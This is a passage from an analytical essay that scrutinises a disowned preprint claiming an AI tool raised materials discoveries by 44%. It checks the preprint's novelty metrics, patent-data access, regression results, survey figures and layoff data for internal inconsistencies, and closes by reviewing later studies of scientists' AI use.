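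His most serious accusation concerns the graph of similarities, which shows almost nothing below 0.2 or above 0.8. He thinks it looks "eerily similar" to one in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, a study by Krieger and colleagues that Toner-Rodgers cited. He thinks this may be decisive evidence, and that Toner-Rodgers probably fabricated the data. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since many graphs have a hump in the middle. It matters more because the formula cannot produce values below 0.5, so the part of the graph between 0.2 and 0.5 must have come from somewhere else.

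Robert Palgrave, who had doubted the preprint from the start because novelty is so hard to define, raised similar technical problems in a thread on Twitter. The difficulty of defining novelty would apply even to an honest study. An alloy with 1% more nickel than an existing one is technically a new composition, but it may behave exactly the same. A compound with a familiar structure can have a valuable property that nobody expected, yet it would rank as less novel by structural similarity than many useless arrangements of atoms.

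### New words and new product lines

Toner-Rodgers measured the novelty of patents with bigrams, which are pairs of neighboring words. An application with many pairs that did not appear in earlier patents may describe something new. He reported that patents from scientists with the AI tool contained more new technical language. The method is reasonable for large numbers of patents, but new vocabulary does not always mean a new idea. For example, scientists who start using AI may describe an ordinary material in terms that their older colleagues never used.

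Toner-Rodgers would also have had trouble getting the text of the patent applications. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. In November 2024, most applications filed after about May 2023 would still have been secret, including those from the months that supplied the headline results. The company would have had to give him its unpublished applications, which are among the most sensitive documents a research laboratory has. Companies sometimes share such records under a strict agreement, but Toner-Rodgers admitted faking his.

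For products, Toner-Rodgers separated prototypes that began a new product line from those that improved an existing one, and reported that the tool increased the share that began new lines. This is probably the most useful of the three measures, because it concerns what the company could sell. It also depends heavily on how the company defines a product line, since a marketing department might call a slightly better coating a new line.

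### The claimed gain in research efficiency

Toner-Rodgers estimated that the tool raised research efficiency by 13 to 15% after accounting for its costs. If efficiency means prototypes per dollar, a 17% increase in prototypes implies that costs rose by only about 2 to 4%:

1.17 / 1.15 ≈ 1.02 and 1.17 / 1.13 ≈ 1.04

If each of the 1,018 scientists cost the company $200,000 a year, this would be an additional $3.5 million to $7 million a year. That could cover a software license, but it seems low for a company that had to develop several advanced models, train them on its own materials, and make and test enough new compounds to raise discoveries by 44%. The scientists could have kept costs down by shifting time from design to testing, but laboratory equipment and raw materials also cost money.

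## Which scientists were said to gain, and why

Toner-Rodgers claimed that the AI tool raised the output of the most productive tenth of scientists by 81% and did little for the bottom third. By his account, the tool took over much of the work of designing materials, so results came to depend on how well scientists judged which candidates to test. This explanation is coherent, but it depends on estimates of individual skill that would have been very hard to make, and the regression that uses those estimates implies an average gain close to zero.

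The 81% gain for the top tenth of scientists is at least compatible with the average gain of 44%. If the top tenth made a quarter of the laboratory's discoveries before the tool arrived, and the bottom third made a tenth, the scientists in between would have to gain about 37%, which is unremarkable.

It is less clear how Toner-Rodgers could have ranked the scientists. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), the high achievers were those who had already patented the most materials. But at the usual rate of 0.12 filings per scientist per year, about 79% of scientists would by chance have no filings in the two years before the rollout, even if all were equally productive, and differences in skill would raise that share. Ranking scientists by the materials they discovered would help, but at least 42% would still tie for last place, so nobody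 could separate the bottom third from those just above it. Older records might break the ties. He could also have credited each discovery to the whole team, but teammates would then have had nearly identical scores.

### From designing materials to judging them

As evidence of how the scientists' work changed, Toner-Rodgers cited 1.6 million entries from their activity logs. That is about 31 entries per person per month, or about 1.5 per working day, a believable rate for people required to log their work. He wrote that he had used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 to sort the entries into idea generation, judgment and experimentation.

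Idea generation supposedly fell from 39% of research time to under 16%, while judgment rose from 23% to 40%. Experimentation, which took up the rest, must have risen from 38% to at least 44%. If total hours stayed the same and experimentation rose to 44%, the scientists spent about 16% more time making and testing materials and discovered 44% more materials. Each hour of experimentation would have produced about 24% more discoveries, so either the candidates had improved or the scientists were choosing better among them.

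Even with real logs, part of the shift could come from changes in how scientists described their work. A scientist who once wrote "worked on new alloy" might write "reviewed AI suggestions for new alloy" after the tool arrived. A language model would probably classify the first entry as idea generation and the second as judgment, even if the scientist had done much the same work both times. Researchers usually guard against this by having people classify a sample of entries from before and after the change and comparing their answers with the model's.

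Toner-Rodgers also wrote that he had fine-tuned Claude 3.5 for the task, meaning he had trained it further on his own examples. Ordinary customers could not do this in 2024. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a preview of fine-tuning for the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service on 10 July. The feature still covered only that model when it became generally available in November. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described Amazon's service as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude.

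Toner-Rodgers may have fine-tuned the model through a private arrangement with AWS, whose specialists had been helping some customers fine-tune "Claude models" since early 2024, though this is unlikely for a PhD student. He may also have fine-tuned Haiku and named the wrong model. Haiku would have been a sensible choice, since Anthropic reported that fine-tuning had raised its accuracy at sorting online comments from 81.5% to 99.6%. Or he may have used "fine-tuned" loosely to mean writing careful instructions. None of these explanations is far-fetched, and the error alone would be a weak reason to doubt the study.

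Claude 3.5 came out in June 2024, but Toner-Rodgers had already attributed more than three-quarters of idea generation to AI in his April draft. If he took that figure from the logs, he must have first sorted them by some other method. A change of method could innocently explain why the figure had dropped to 57% by September, but it would also mean that two ways of sorting the same entries gave results about 20 percentage points apart on a central finding.

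### Estimating each scientist's skills

To show that judgment determined who gained, Toner-Rodgers needed a score for each scientist's judgment and another for skill in idea generation. He estimated both from records of who had worked on which material. In simplified form, the method fits an equation such as

yₘ = Σ wⱼₘθⱼ + uₘ

Here yₘ is how well material m turned out, wⱼₘ is scientist j's share of the relevant work on it, θⱼ is that scientist's skill, and uₘ is everything else that affected the result. Suppose Ana's candidates succeed 60% of the time when Ben helps choose them and 40% of the time when Carla does. The method attributes the gap to a difference in judgment between Ben and Carla. If Ben and Carla always worked on the same materials in the same proportions, the method could not estimate their skills separately.

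The estimates are valid only under two assumptions. The first is that managers did not assign people to materials according to how promising the materials were, beyond what the records captured. If the best judges got the hardest problems, they would fail more often and look worse than they were. The second is that a team's result is the sum of its members' individual contributions. This may not hold in real teams, since a careful skeptic can contribute much more when paired with a colleague who has wild ideas than when paired with another skeptic.

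Toner-Rodgers would also have had little data for measuring each scientist's skills. At the usual rate, the scientists would have discovered about 1,050 materials before their teams received the tool, roughly one for each person he wanted to measure. He would therefore have needed detailed records of the failures too, and even then many of the scores would have been mostly noise. Such noise normally makes strong and weak judges look more alike than they are, yet he reported sharp differences between them.

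### An average effect close to zero

He then tested whether the tool helped skilled scientists more. The regression extends the one for the headline results:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δDᵢₜ + β₁(Dᵢₜ × Iᵢ) + β₂(Dᵢₜ × Jᵢ) + εᵢₜ

Iᵢ is skill in idea generation and Jᵢ is skill in judgment, and the other terms work as before. For any one scientist, the effect of the tool is

δ + β₁Iᵢ + β₂Jᵢ

Toner-Rodgers centered the skill scores on zero, so a positive score means above average and a negative score means below average. The two skill terms therefore average to zero across all scientists, which leaves only δ, so δ should be the average effect of the tool in this regression.

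The preprint reports a δ of 0.0015, which is not statistically significant, and no ordinary change of units turns it into a gain of 44%. The headline estimate for materials was about 0.20, on a usual level of 0.43. If Toner-Rodgers had switched from yearly to monthly rates per scientist, δ should still have been about 0.017, or 11 times the printed value. If he had used the logarithm of output, 0.0015 would mean a gain of 0.15%.

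Toner-Rodgers may have forgotten to center the scores. If zero stood for a scientist with no skill, δ would be the effect on that scientist, and his theory predicts a value near zero. The table would then support his account, but his description of the table would be wrong. As printed, the table shows that the tool helped scientists with good judgment and hurt those with bad judgment about equally, with no overall gain.

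### Why the order of testing matters

Toner-Rodgers borrowed his account of judgment from the model of scientific search in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023). In that model, an innovator faces a vast number of possible designs. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2ᴺ combinations. Each has a predicted probability of success q, every test costs c, and the first success is worth 1. The best strategy is to test the designs in descending order of q, stopping at the first success or when q falls below c, because a test then costs more than its expected return.

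Better predictions move the good designs up the list. Agrawal and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, this makes success more likely, shortens the search and increases profit. The model works the same way whether the predictions come from theory, intuition or AI.

Suppose a scientist has ten candidate materials, three of them viable, and can run only four tests. Testing in random order would find 4 × 3/10 = 1.2 viable materials on average. A scientist with perfect judgment would test the three viable ones first and find them all. If the scientist needed only one viable material, finding it would take 2.75 tests on average in random order and one test with perfect judgment.

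What a new tool does for each scientist depends on how it changes the list:

| Candidates | Viable | Found in four tests, random order (average) | Found in four tests, perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 4 |

If the tool doubles the number of candidates and the same proportion are viable, the perfect judge gains a third and the random tester gains nothing, which matches the pattern Toner-Rodgers reported. If the tool instead makes each candidate more likely to work, as in the last row, the random tester gains 67% and the perfect judge still gains a third. His result therefore requires a tool that mostly produced more candidates, with little improvement in the average one. That would be surprising, because the tool was supposedly trained on the company's own test results.

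Toner-Rodgers summarized the scientists' choices with discovery curves, which plot the share of candidates that proved viable at each position in the order of testing. In the example, random testing gives a flat curve at 30%, while perfect judgment gives 100% for the first three tests and zero after that. He reported that the curve for strong judges started high and fell, because they tested the best candidates first. The curve for the weakest judges was nearly flat, so they did little better than chance. The Decoder wrote in *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams* that they would "waste resources testing false positives", candidates that look promising but fail.

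Such curves are informative only if the skill scores come from different tests than the curves do. If the same tests supply both, a scientist whose first few choices happen to succeed will get a high judgment score and a steep curve, so luck alone could produce a convincing graph.

The division of labor is also a little strange. Agrawal and colleagues were mainly interested in AI as a way to rank candidates. A company that could build the tool in the preprint could presumably have made it rank its own suggestions, which would have given scientists with poor judgment most of the help they needed. Experienced scientists might still have had knowledge the model lacked, such as which compounds would be very hard to manufacture. But it is hard to see why a quarter of the laboratory's scientists would have gone on testing almost at random for months when a rough ranking was available.

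### The dismissals

The preprint also describes layoffs that seem to independently confirm that judgment had become more valuable. Toner-Rodgers wrote that during a reorganization in the last month of the sample, the company fired 3% of its researchers but hired enough new ones to grow overall. In the passage that The BS Detector quotes, scientists in the bottom quarter for judgment had nearly a 10% chance of being fired, compared with less than 2% for everyone else.

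The percentages are consistent with one another. About 25 people from the bottom quarter and fewer than 15 from the rest would make at most 40, and 3% of 1,018 is about 31. The preprint's graph counted people who were "fired or reassigned", so only about ten could have been reassigned rather than fired. A reorganization that small is a weak reason to drop a month of data, although the new hires could also have disrupted the teams.

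Toner-Rodgers's scores predicted dismissal surprisingly well, given how noisy they would have been. Some link is plausible, since managers may well fire people who waste money on hopeless experiments and would not need the scores to identify them. But The BS Detector found the dismissals too convenient to believe, because they supported the theory and happened in the one month that the main analysis left out.

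### The survey

Toner-Rodgers also reported a survey of the scientists. He wrote that 82% of the 447 respondents were less satisfied with their work because of the tool. Quanta Magazine repeated his explanation that they had lost the most creative part of their jobs, and quoted one of the supposed scientists: "I couldn't help feeling that much of my education is now worthless."

The 447 replies came from 44% of the scientists, and unhappy employees may have been more eager to answer. The share of the laboratory that was less satisfied could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were less satisfied, to 92%, if all of them were. The survey came after everyone had the tool, so there was no group without it for comparison. Scientists in the first wave had to remember how they had felt a year or more earlier, and people's memories of an old job tend to depend on how they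 feel about the new one.

Quanta Magazine asked other researchers about the result before MIT disowned the paper. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that the industrial scientists had lost their autonomy and become more like technicians carrying out ideas generated by a machine. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke, said that in his field, where AI now predicts the shapes of proteins, "satisfaction is way up". Both views are plausible, but the survey whose result Listgarten was explaining may never have taken place. The magazine later marked every reference to the preprint with an asterisk.

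One question asked scientists to rate from 1 to 10 how useful four things were for evaluating the AI's suggestions: scientific training, experience with similar materials, intuition and experience with similar tools. Better judges rated the first three higher than other scientists did and the last about the same. The BS Detector calls this contrived and questions why good judges would give higher ratings at all. A fairly simple answer is that people with useful training are more likely to say that training is useful. The blog's criticism of how neat the results are overall is more persuasive, since the scientists' own estimates of how they spent their time also agreed with the logs.

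To compare the replies with judgment, Toner-Rodgers had to match each one to a named employee or an identification code, yet the questionnaire promised anonymity. Researchers sometimes carelessly say "anonymous" when they mean that they will keep names confidential, but the difference matters to employees whose company is about to fire people. University ethics boards check for this kind of promise.

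The figures for the scientists' tenure are also inconsistent. An appendix table on the survey gives averages of 8.3 and 10.6 years for the two groups it compares, while the balance table gives 7.1 years for the whole sample. If the two groups are the scientists who answered the survey and those who did not, the overall average must lie between the two group averages. Based on the number of replies, it would be 9.3 or 9.6 years, depending on which group had the longer tenure. For both tables to describe the same people, Toner-Rodgers would have had to measure tenure on two dates more than two years apart, and a comparison of who answered a survey gives no obvious reason to do that.

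### Later evidence on AI and scientists' output

Researchers have since collected real data on how scientists use AI, though mostly on different questions. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of scientists. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the survey's size as 637 researchers in the US and UK. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which fits the warning by Agrawal and colleagues that better ideas are of limited use without more capacity to test them. But the time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Codreanu and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, did not compare discoveries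 with and without AI.

The evidence on who benefits from AI comes mainly from publications. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, found that AI was associated with greater impact for individual scientists and a narrower range of research overall. Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, reports that they analyzed 42 million papers and found that scientists who adopted AI published more, were cited more and advanced faster. This may be because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. Two studies from November 2026 measured use rather than output. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covered 207,000 research sessions, and Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. In a survey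 for the second study, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. None of this work validates the preprint, because none of it examined the supposed company or tested whether scientists with better judgment gain more from AI.
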